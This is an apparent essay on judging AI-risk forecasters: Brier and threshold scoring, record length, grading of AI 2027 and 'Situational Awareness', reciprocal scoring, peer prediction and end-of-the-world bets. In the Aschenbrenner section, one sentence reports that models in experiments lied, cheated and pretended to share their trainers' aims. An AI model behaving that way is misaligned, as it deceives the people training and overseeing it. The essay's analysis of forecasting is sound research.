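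The same thing happens in the 100-question example. On the ten events that happened, the alarmist had given 60%, the informed dissenter 32.5% on average and the consensus follower 10%. Their mean Brier scores on those ten are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.81, so the alarmist scores best by a wide margin despite coming last on the full set. Among the economists Denrell and Fang studied, the best predictor of extreme events had the worst overall record, which suggests that this is common outside simulations too. Looking only at the 90 events that didn't happen would be just as misleading, because the person who always said 0% would have a perfect score.

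The simplest remedy is to group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, which is a check of calibration. In the simulation, the outcome averages 0.5 both when the best forecaster says 0.5 and when the extremist says 3. In the 100-question example, the event happened ten of the hundred times the alarmist said 60%, and eight of the twenty times the dissenter said 40%.

Organisers who care mainly about disasters may still want a score that emphasises them. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency comparing two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy rain alone. If the agency counts only the hours when at least 20 mm fell, B's developers do best by forecasting as if heavy rain were certain. If it counts the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can forecast exactly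 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A. If it counts only the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can forecast 19.9 mm and avoid any comparison.

Taggart's solution is to score every case, but only for errors that matter above a level *a* chosen beforehand. For a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, the penalty is

- 0 if both are below *a*
- (y − x)² if both are above it
- (y − a)² if only the outcome is above it
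- (x − y)² − (a − y)² if only the forecast is above it

Suppose forecasters estimate the largest loss from an AI-enabled attack in a year, in billions of dollars, and the organisers set *a* at 10.

| Forecast | Actual loss | Ordinary squared error | Taggart's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 225 | 100 |
| 15 | 5 | 100 | 75 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Forecasters lose points for false alarms as well as for missed disasters, so constant alarm no longer earns a good score, and they do best by reporting the average they expect. For yes-or-no questions, fixing the weights on decision thresholds in advance has the same effect. With thresholds from 1% to 20%, the dissenter came first and the alarmist last.

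### How long a record must be

The informed dissenter beat the consensus follower by an average of 0.0225 per question, but the difference varied greatly between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.137. On the 20 questions where she said 40%, she gained 0.45 on each of the 8 events that happened and lost 0.15 on each of the 12 that didn't. On the 80 questions where she said 2.5%, she gained about 0.01 on each of the 78 events that didn't happen and lost 0.14 on each of the 2 that did.

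The standard error of an average over n independent questions is the standard deviation divided by √n. For her lead to be two standard errors, the usual rough test for ruling out luck, the record must have

n = (2 × 0.137 / 0.0225)² ≈ 150 questions.

After 100 questions, her lead would typically be only 1.6 standard errors. With 150, it would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance, and she would need about 300 for an 80% chance of passing the test. These figures are for the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, she would need about 90 questions instead of 150 to have an even chance of passing.

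Identifying the alarmist takes far less evidence. After ten questions, the alarmist's Brier score would be better than the consensus follower's only if at least four of the ten events had happened, and the chance of that is about 1%. A short record is therefore enough to identify someone who exaggerates wildly, but not someone who knows more than the consensus.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are often linked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Other forecasters also guessed too low on a coding test, the length of software task that AI can complete, and AI companies' revenue.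 Todd attributes his own early misses largely to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who guessed wrong about that was likely to get all these questions wrong, so the four misses may provide little more evidence about a forecaster's skill than one would.

If questions come in groups of m, and the forecaster's leads within a group have a correlation of r, the number needed grows by a factor of

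1 + (m − 1) × r.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number of questions needed rises from 150 to 555. If every question belongs to the same group, no number is enough, because even thousands give only about as much information as three independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation exactly, but a grader can recalculate the score leaving out one theme at a time, such as all questions that depend on the speed of AI progress. If the person's lead disappears when one theme is left out, it came from a single bet on that theme.

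### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has one of the longer records. Since 2018, its authors have ended each edition with several predictions for the next twelve months and graded them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. They never edit the original wording and publish a reason for each verdict.

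The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. If the 69 predictions were independent, the 48% rate would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. The scoring of partial hits also matters, because counting them all as hits would raise the rate to 67%, and five of the ten latest predictions were partial hits.

The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions describe unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is reasonable, but they gave no probabilities and recorded no consensus forecast. If informed people at the time would have given these events a 25% chance on average, we would expect about 17 correct predictions, and 33 is excellent. If they would have given them 50%, we would expect 34 or 35, and the authors added nothing to what informed people already thought. Forecasters could still estimate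 those chances now, but they would know how things turned out.

The scores for separate topics are even weaker evidence because they rest on so few predictions. With half credit, the ten predictions about industry scored 75% and the four about geopolitics scored 38%. Counting only strict hits, the scores were 7 out of 10 and 1 out of 4, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six.

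Many of the predictions graded as misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. They were right not to change the grade, because almost any prediction can come true if its deadline can be extended. But a yes-or-no grade for a single date loses information. If they had given the event a 15% chance within one year and 60% within four, a grader could have credited them for seeing where things were heading.

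### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They filled it with numbers so that people could check it. The title is confusing because 2027 was the year they thought most likely, while their median dates were later. If the milestones arrive in 2029, a critic can call the scenario wrong, and its authors can say that 2029 was well within what they expected.

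*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's first assessment of its own scenario. It measures the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so a development that was due in two months but took four went at 50% of the predicted pace. Overall, it puts progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace and judges most of the other predictions to be on schedule. The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because 7 of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders deserve credit for choosing the method that made them look worse, but they could have chosen either method after seeing the results.

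Other people have reached different conclusions from similar facts. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), progress was only about a month behind at the end of September 2025. But the story was six months old by then, so a one-month delay means progress was at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mainly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The graders themselves estimated that AI's boost to research speed was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

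A third reader tracks 53 predictions from the story and rates 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. From these figures, a critic could correctly say that 26% have come true, and an admirer could correctly say that 87% of those with a clear status are on schedule or better.

Comparing AI 2027 with a baseline, such as AI Digest's survey of 421 people, makes it easier to see what its forecasts added. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. The survey's respondents also guessed too high, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the real figure was 81%. AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, and it reached about $20 billion, while the respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading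 companies by half. AI 2027 seems to have been no better than the survey on the coding test, but better on revenue.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the story had been far too fast. That makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a record of someone's accuracy has to keep its expired predictions. Their biggest error was on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, and they wondered afterwards whether they should have chosen a different measure. Perhaps they should have, but any forecaster can find a reason to doubt the measure that went worst. The forecasts from this update on assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a grader will have to void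 them if someone does.

Another weakness of stories as evidence is that a long one contains hundreds of details, so a reader who looks for matches with real events will find some. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, which had contributed more cautious forecasts to the original project, lists striking matches, such as an AI model that became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code. But its author admits to having no way to measure how many details were right or how close they were. For a fair comparison, someone would have to list the details before looking for matches and estimate how likely each was when the story came out.

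Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecast dates in both directions. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones had slipped to late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put it at mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers by the end of 2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

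Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They acknowledge this and discuss why the model failed. One such surprise proves little, and it may not have happened, because METR put the total speed-up from all causes anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At the low end, the speed-up from AI would be less than 1.7.

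Good forecasters revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but revisions make selective quotation easy. If the milestone arrives in 2027, admirers can quote the original story and the November update, and critics can quote the dates given in between. A grader should score every version, weighted by how long it stood, as Metaculus does with revised forecasts.

### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay arguing that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also predicted enormous investment in computing power, a race with China and a government takeover of the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028. At least three people have graded the essay independently of him.

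In *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026), Anthropic's Claude did the substantive grading of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions, and Google's Gemini criticised the grading. Claude found that investment had run ahead of his predictions and benchmark performance had roughly matched them, but the government had responded more slowly than he expected. A scorecard from the essay's second anniversary rated three of eight predictions on track, one wrong and four undecided. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which used evidence up to May 2026, similarly found that most of his calls on technology and energy had held up, while most of his political ones had not. For example, he expected export controls on chips to tighten, but they loosened.

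The graders agree on the broad picture, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The anniversary scorecard also relied on Claude to collect its evidence, so two of the three graders could share the same mistakes. None of them could score probabilities, because Aschenbrenner gave few. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that anyone who read specialist reports on the chip industry could have worked out most of his successful calls, though few people put them together. By that standard he had real information, but less than his number of correct calls suggests.

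Several verdicts depended on how the grader read the essay. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade as companies guarded their secrets, but by mid-2026 Chinese open models were only a few months behind the best private ones. The anniversary scorecard rated this his one clear failure. The grader admitted that Aschenbrenner might have meant only that the very best models would stay private, as they have, but chose the reading a careful person would have taken from the essay in 2024. A reader objected that open models were still far behind, and that investors' spending showed they expected private models to keep their advantage. The grader kept the verdict but said a gap of more than 18 months across two generations of models would change it.

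The revenue forecast shows the danger of grading early. Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. Claude marked him down in March because the best estimate was then $60 billion. A reader objected that it wasn't yet April, and the publisher softened the wording. By July, as Todd notes, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, so the forecast was right if he meant the industry rather than a single company.

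The essay contains reassurance as well as warnings. Aschenbrenner thought researchers would probably solve the technical problem of keeping advanced AI under control, partly because models tend to learn what their trainers intend. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says this claim has probably held up worst, since models in later experiments lied, cheated and pretended to share their trainers' aims. In *How did Leopold do?*, Claude credits him for warning that safety and security precautions were inadequate. Both verdicts can be right, but a grader who collected only his warnings would have missed the reassurance.

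### Who should do the grading

Authors who grade their own warnings know what they meant but have the strongest reason to be lenient. The State of AI Report tells readers to treat its partial verdicts with suspicion, and AI 2027 published results that embarrassed its authors. Self-grading can therefore be honest, but readers can't rely on that. Critics have the opposite bias and are more likely to notice a dropped measure.

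Language models are cheap enough to grade everything a person has said, but they don't remove the need for judgement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. She scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised a child's birthday party by then without anyone reporting it, and Sol disagreed. The forecast about a mathematics paper fit for a top journal was harder for the models to score. AI had proved results that were good enough, but several people doubted it could write them up.

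Two such rulings can decide how good a forecaster looks. Suppose the year had ended in August, with the other eight forecasts settled as Cotra then judged them. Her mean Brier score would be 0.10 if the party counted and the paper didn't, and 0.22 if the rulings were reversed. A perfectly calibrated person making the same forecasts should expect 0.16, so she would look very good under the first pair of rulings and poor under the second.

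A model may be biased towards its maker when the forecast concerns that company. A model with access to the outcome also can't reliably estimate what people would have expected beforehand, so the baseline should come from forecasts recorded at the time.

The best arrangement combines all three kinds of grader. A model collects the statements and removes the names and probabilities. Two people with opposing views separately rule on whether each event happened, and an outsider settles any disagreements. The graders publish the forecaster's score under each side's rulings and under the final rulings. If the forecaster beats the baseline under both sides' rulings, readers needn't worry about who was biased.

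### A public register of warnings and reassurances

All this would be easier if someone recorded forecasts when people made them. Katja Grace proposes rich track records of past alarms, but they should also include reassurances. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A register of warnings alone would omit both the survey's mistake and Marcus's.

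There is also a mathematical reason to record both. Suppose a probability of 20% or more counts as a warning. In the 100-question example, the informed dissenter gave 20 warnings and 8 came true. If the register held only those 20, nobody could tell how many events she had missed. With all 100 forecasts, a reader can see that she warned of 8 of the 10 events that happened and 12 of the 90 that didn't, so she was six times as likely to warn when a harm followed as when none did. By Stephenson's condition, if a precaution costs less than 40% of the loss it prevents, heeding her is better than never acting. The alarmist's ratio is 1. Readers can calculate these ratios only from a full record.

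Each entry in the register needs the warning's exact words, date, probability and deadline, the rule for deciding whether it came true, and the consensus forecast on the day it was made. If the register relied on volunteers, it would fill with careful people who already make precise forecasts, because famous commentators have little to gain from joining. Its staff would have to enter public statements by officials, executives and campaigners themselves, choosing the sources in advance and giving each person a few weeks to correct the wording or add a probability. Some will refuse, and staff can record that in the entry. If people respond by speaking more vaguely, the register's count of unscorable statements will rise.

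The disagreement over the November 2026 update would be a good early entry. The update forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance a little below 50% and thinks that many people are only now making forecast changes they should have made months ago. The two sides have not yet agreed on who will decide whether such an AI exists, or on how much of a slowdown would void the forecast. They could settle both points before 2027 begins.

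## Scoring warnings that cannot be settled in time

A scoring rule can score a forecast only once the outcome is known. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the people who predicted it, so their forecasts can only count against them. Someone who cares only about their score does best by reporting a 0% chance of extinction, whatever they believe. Prediction markets have the same problem, because a trader who bets against extinction wins whenever anyone is left to settle the bet.

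Organisers could settle a forecast for 2100, but the reward would come too late to be much of an incentive. If savings earn 4% a year, a promise of $100 at the end of 2100 is worth about $5.50 today. To avoid the wait, people have tried scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts, making bets in which money changes hands in advance, and scoring forecasts of smaller events that come sooner.

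### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. The method has five steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts.
2. They divide these people into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. Each person discusses the question with teammates and submits a forecast.
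4. The organisers find each team's median forecast.
5. They pay each person according to the squared gap between his or her forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the gap, the larger the payment.

If team B's median forecast for the probability of an AI disaster by 2100 is 3%, a member of team A who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.0004, the square of the difference, and one who said 20% gets a penalty of 0.0289. The organizers can pay everyone that week instead of waiting until 2100.

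The method relies on each team expecting the other to look for the truth. The most accurate answer is then the one that everybody can expect everybody else to choose, as Scott Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. But other answers can be stable too. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. A lazy forecaster would say 0, one who did a quick web search would say 100 million, and one who modelled the question carefully would say 500 million. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing alone. If one of them always works hard, the others know this, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same number, then only the careful answer is stable.

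The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would be settled within four weeks, including the price of oil, new Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. In the first, the five most accurate people would win $100 each. In the second, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a lottery would decide the five winners. Errors below are scaled so that the lottery group's mean is 0, and lower is better.

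| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

Paying people to match the superforecasters worked about as well as paying them for accuracy. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values that each person thought plausible. But that measure is flawed because it adds up the squared gaps between the outcome and five points in the range, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number five times. The group paid to match the superforecasters gave wider ranges on most questions, which may be the only reason it scored worse.

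A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the participants were trying to predict the forecasts of people who were trying to be accurate. The experiment didn't test what happens when two teams forecast the year 2100 and each tries only to predict the other's forecasts.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19, first with no change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Some of the rankings fit later research. But both teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by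 the end of September. Agreement between two skilled teams shows that they reason alike, but both can make the same mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists forecast catastrophes between June and October 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money went to arguments that persuaded other participants, forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what others would guess, rather than to predictions of extinction. In their 2022 proposals for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend "shadowing", pairing every question that will take years to settle with a question about the other team's median answer, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

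### Whether it rewards conformity

Critics of reciprocal scoring worry that it rewards people for repeating what others think. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has read an important article in a language that few others know. If she expects the other team to have missed it, she will score best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%.

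The answer depends heavily on how likely the other team is to find the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is a confidential test result at one AI company, and each person on the other team has a 0.1% chance of learning about it, so there is a 95% chance that nobody does. The consensus is 10%, but a dissenter who knows the result believes 40%. Even if a single discoverer would convince the whole team, she should expect the other team's median to be about 11.5%. She therefore earns the most by reporting 11.5%, and someone who follows the consensus without any evidence earns almost as much.

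Rewarding forecasters for matching one another's forecasts can produce conformity even when nobody has a secret. Suppose everyone starts out expecting the worst AI-enabled attack of the decade to cost $10 billion. One forecaster's evidence points to $30 billion, and she gives it the same weight as the starting estimate, so her honest forecast is $20 billion. She expects other people's evidence to average $20 billion as well. But they will also give half the weight to the starting estimate, so she expects their forecasts to average $15 billion and should report that number to match them. If the others reason the same way, they will move closer to $10 billion, and so should she. When people care only about the prize, this continues until everyone reports $10 billion.

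The researchers' formal model avoids this result by assuming that forecasters start with no shared estimate and care at least a little about being right. If the forecaster in the example cares as much about the truth as about the prize, she reports about $16.7 billion. The distortion also nearly disappears when teams pool strong evidence, because they then give little weight to the starting estimate. That condition fits Covid-19 in August 2020 much better than it fits extinction by AI, for which the evidence is thin and people's starting views differ widely.

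Publishing a tournament's results can make later forecasters more likely to give a conventional answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. Anyone who has to guess what a new panel will say about AI extinction can use those medians without doing any further work.

Organisers can reduce these problems by paying separately for sharing evidence and for interpreting it. The informed dissenter needs a way to show her evidence to both teams, and a reward that depends on how far it moves their forecasts. The 2022 tournament's prizes for persuasion were a step in this direction, though persuasive arguments aren't always sound. Once everybody has the evidence, reciprocal scoring can reward people for working out what it implies.

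### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can reward a minority for disagreeing with the majority. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The organisers then reward answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose they ask 1,000 AI researchers whether the chance of extinction from AI this century is above 5%. Everyone thinks it equally likely that 40% of researchers privately believe "yes" or that only 10% do. A researcher who believes "yes" treats her own opinion as a clue. It makes the 40% case four times as likely as the 10% case, so she predicts that 34% will say yes. By the same reasoning, a researcher who believes "no" predicts 22%. The score for an answer is

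ln(share who gave the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Higher is better.

| True state of opinion | Answer | Share who gave it | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% believe "yes" | Yes | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |
| | No | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| 10% believe "yes" | Yes | 10% | 23% | −0.83 |
| | No | 90% | 77% | +0.16 |

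If 40% of researchers believe "yes", they are in the minority but still earn a reward for saying so, because their answer is more common than people predicted. A researcher who believes "yes" expects to score +0.17 by saying so and −0.12 by answering "no". A researcher who believes "no" expects +0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for answering "yes". A second part of the score rewards people for accurately predicting the share giving each answer.

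This could bring out a worry that many people hold but few admit to, as in early 2020, when some feared looking foolish. But it rewards opinions whether or not they are accurate. If an unfounded fear has spread further than people realise, everyone who reports it is rewarded. A lone informed dissenter does badly. If she is the only one of the 1,000 to say "yes" and the others predicted that 1% would, she scores −2.3. The theory assumes that her opinion is a clue to what others think, which is not true when it rests on evidence that only she has seen.

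In *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, participants give only their answers. The organisers have to know how participants' opinions are correlated, as the researchers do in the example. The organisers turn each answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say, then score that forecast. The forecast that the colleague will say yes is 34% after a "yes" and 22% after a "no". With a proper scoring rule, participants get the best expected score by answering honestly if their colleagues do too.

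Everybody saying "no" regardless of belief is also a stable outcome, and it scores better than honesty. Each person's logarithmic penalty is then 0.25. If everybody is honest, those who believe "no" can expect a penalty of 0.53, and those who believe "yes" 0.64. A profession that would rather not discuss a danger could therefore get the best scores by never mentioning it.

### Markets that settle themselves

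Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer prediction with the market scoring rule. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and change the current one. After each change, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone before them receives

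r × ln(new forecast / old forecast) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − new forecast) / (1 − old forecast)].

The market can't score a forecaster against the very next one, because she could get a better score by lying. In one of the researchers' examples, the forecast starts at 50%. The first forecaster's evidence could move her to either 49% or 99%, and it moves her to 49%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing, so he will copy whatever she reports. If she is scored on how closely the two forecasts match, an honest report of 49% gives her a logarithmic penalty of 0.69, while claiming 99% gives her a penalty of only about 0.06.

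If many people with evidence of their own forecast in between, her lie has little effect on the final forecast. Suppose each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. By the researchers' formula, 21 later forecasters are enough for her to expect the final forecast to be within 1 percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, 149 are needed. Their evidence must also be independent given the truth, which is hard to achieve when forecasters have read the same few papers on AI risk.

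An informed dissenter who moves the forecast from 10% to 40% earns 0.311 if the final forecast is 40%, and loses 0.226 if later forecasters push it back to 10%. She breaks even if the final forecast is about 23%. In the model, later forecasters always believe her, because everyone starts with the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and can infer each person's evidence from their forecast. Real forecasters would have to decide whether she was an informed dissenter or an alarmist. But she has a strong reason to publish her evidence, since she profits only if it convinces later forecasters.

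The market can still settle on an uninformative answer. If everyone expects everyone else to repeat the same number, each person does best by repeating it too. But then nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone except the first person earns nothing, which is less than they would earn by forecasting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market with real people, and they describe the results of the few experiments on earlier peer methods as mixed.

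| Method | What it assumes | Does it pay a lone informed dissenter? | What do people earn by agreeing on an uninformative answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Skilled teams with the same strong evidence | Only if the other team finds her evidence | The full prize |
| Bayesian truth serum | A large group whose members see their own opinions as typical | Only if people expected even fewer to agree with her | Nothing |
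| Peer prediction | Organisers who know how opinions go together | Rarely, because a colleague will probably contradict her | Possibly more than for honesty |
| Self-resolving market | Many forecasters with independent evidence and shared starting beliefs | Yes, if later forecasters believe her | Nothing |

### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, but can be paid in advance and repay more if the world survives. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

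Let X be the money paid now, Y the repayment, T the number of years and p the probability that the world ends. Let d be the rate at which money loses value to a person each year for ordinary reasons, after inflation. If both people would otherwise spend the money, the pessimist gains when X is worth more than the expected repayment, (1 − p)Y/(1 + d)^T. The break-even probability is therefore

p = 1 − X(1 + d)^T / Y.

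With d at zero, Yudkowsky should accept the bet if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%, and Caplan should accept if he thinks it is below 50%. Other values of d give very different answers. In 2026, Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, another believer in imminent danger, who will owe him $500 on the date in 2030 when the Yudkowsky bet ends (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The table rounds the length of this second bet up to four years.

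| Yearly loss of value (d) | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

A shorter bet is easier to interpret because ordinary impatience affects it less. The risk of default also makes the figure harder to interpret. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, the 2017 bet, with d at 2%, would be worth taking only if he put the chance of doom below 19%, rather than below 35%.

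Ordinary loans make it even harder to infer beliefs about doom from the terms of the bet. A bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation gets a better deal from the bank, no matter how sure he is of doom. An optimist who would otherwise have saved the money can ignore the probability of doom, because doom would make his savings worthless too. Caplan called the 2017 agreement primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

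The borrower's belief also raises the risk of default, because someone who is sure the world will end has little reason to save for the repayment. If he does set aside enough to repay the debt, or offers it as security, he can't spend that money before the end he expects, so the advance does him little good and he has less reason to bet.

Neither pessimist's bet is a reliable measure of what he believed. Yudkowsky, who had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, said he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world, and that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. Colbourn accepted a larger bet in 2024, in which an opponent of his forecast gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI and Colbourn promised to repay twice as much after 2027. He said he mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was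 irregular. Such bets publicly commit people to a date and a definition, but organisers who want a probability should ask for one separately.

### Short-run questions as stand-ins

Forecasters can also avoid the problem by betting on something that both sides will live to see. In August 2026, the parties to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) staked $300,000 on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, at odds with a break-even probability of 20%. Similarly, organisers can score forecasts of a $1 billion cyberattack and give more weight to the most accurate people's forecasts of extinction.

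For this to work, the indicators must be related to the distant danger, and skill at forecasting the indicators must carry over to forecasting the danger. If organisers choose the top tenth of forecasters on short-run questions, and skill is normally distributed, the chosen group will be about 1.75 standard deviations better than average on those questions. Their expected lead on long-run questions is 1.75 times the correlation between the two kinds of skill. With a correlation of 0.5, they would lead by about 0.9 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1, they would lead by less than 0.2, and choosing them would hardly help.

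Nobody knows how strongly short-run and long-run accuracy are correlated for AI risk. To estimate this, organisers could ask the same people the same kinds of question with deadlines of one, three, ten and twenty years, and measure how quickly the early leaders' advantage shrinks. They could also check whether people who changed their long-run forecasts when an indicator occurred did better at the next deadline than those who didn't. The paired questions that Karger and colleagues recommend allow a third test. If the people who best predicted another team's forecasts are also the most accurate when the events are settled, reciprocal scores deserve more trust on questions that will never be settled.

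The 2022 tournament has begun to provide such evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on them. But those questions cover three years at most, and a link that holds over that period may not hold over eighty years.

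Karger and colleagues accept that forecasting accuracy may fall quickly towards chance as the horizon lengthens. They expect the most useful forecasters to be those who revise short-range forecasts quickly enough for officials to adjust their policies, rather than visionaries who can see decades ahead. They think a tournament could save many lives even if it improved forecasts only one to five years out. This is a good argument for holding tournaments, but it does little to support the extinction probabilities that tournaments produce.

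### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research or as a help to private companies. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on the forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. This matters especially when a restriction would do most of its harm to some people, as restrictions on openly releasing AI models would to companies that depend on those models.

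Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but there are no cases similar to extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate from the AI specialists was at least a hundred times a low one from the superforecasters.

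A forecaster's record could justify trusting such a judgement, but they argue that no record can show skill at estimating tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Both know the true probabilities and report them, except that one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of detecting that this forecaster is worse. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of tiny risks can't be detected.

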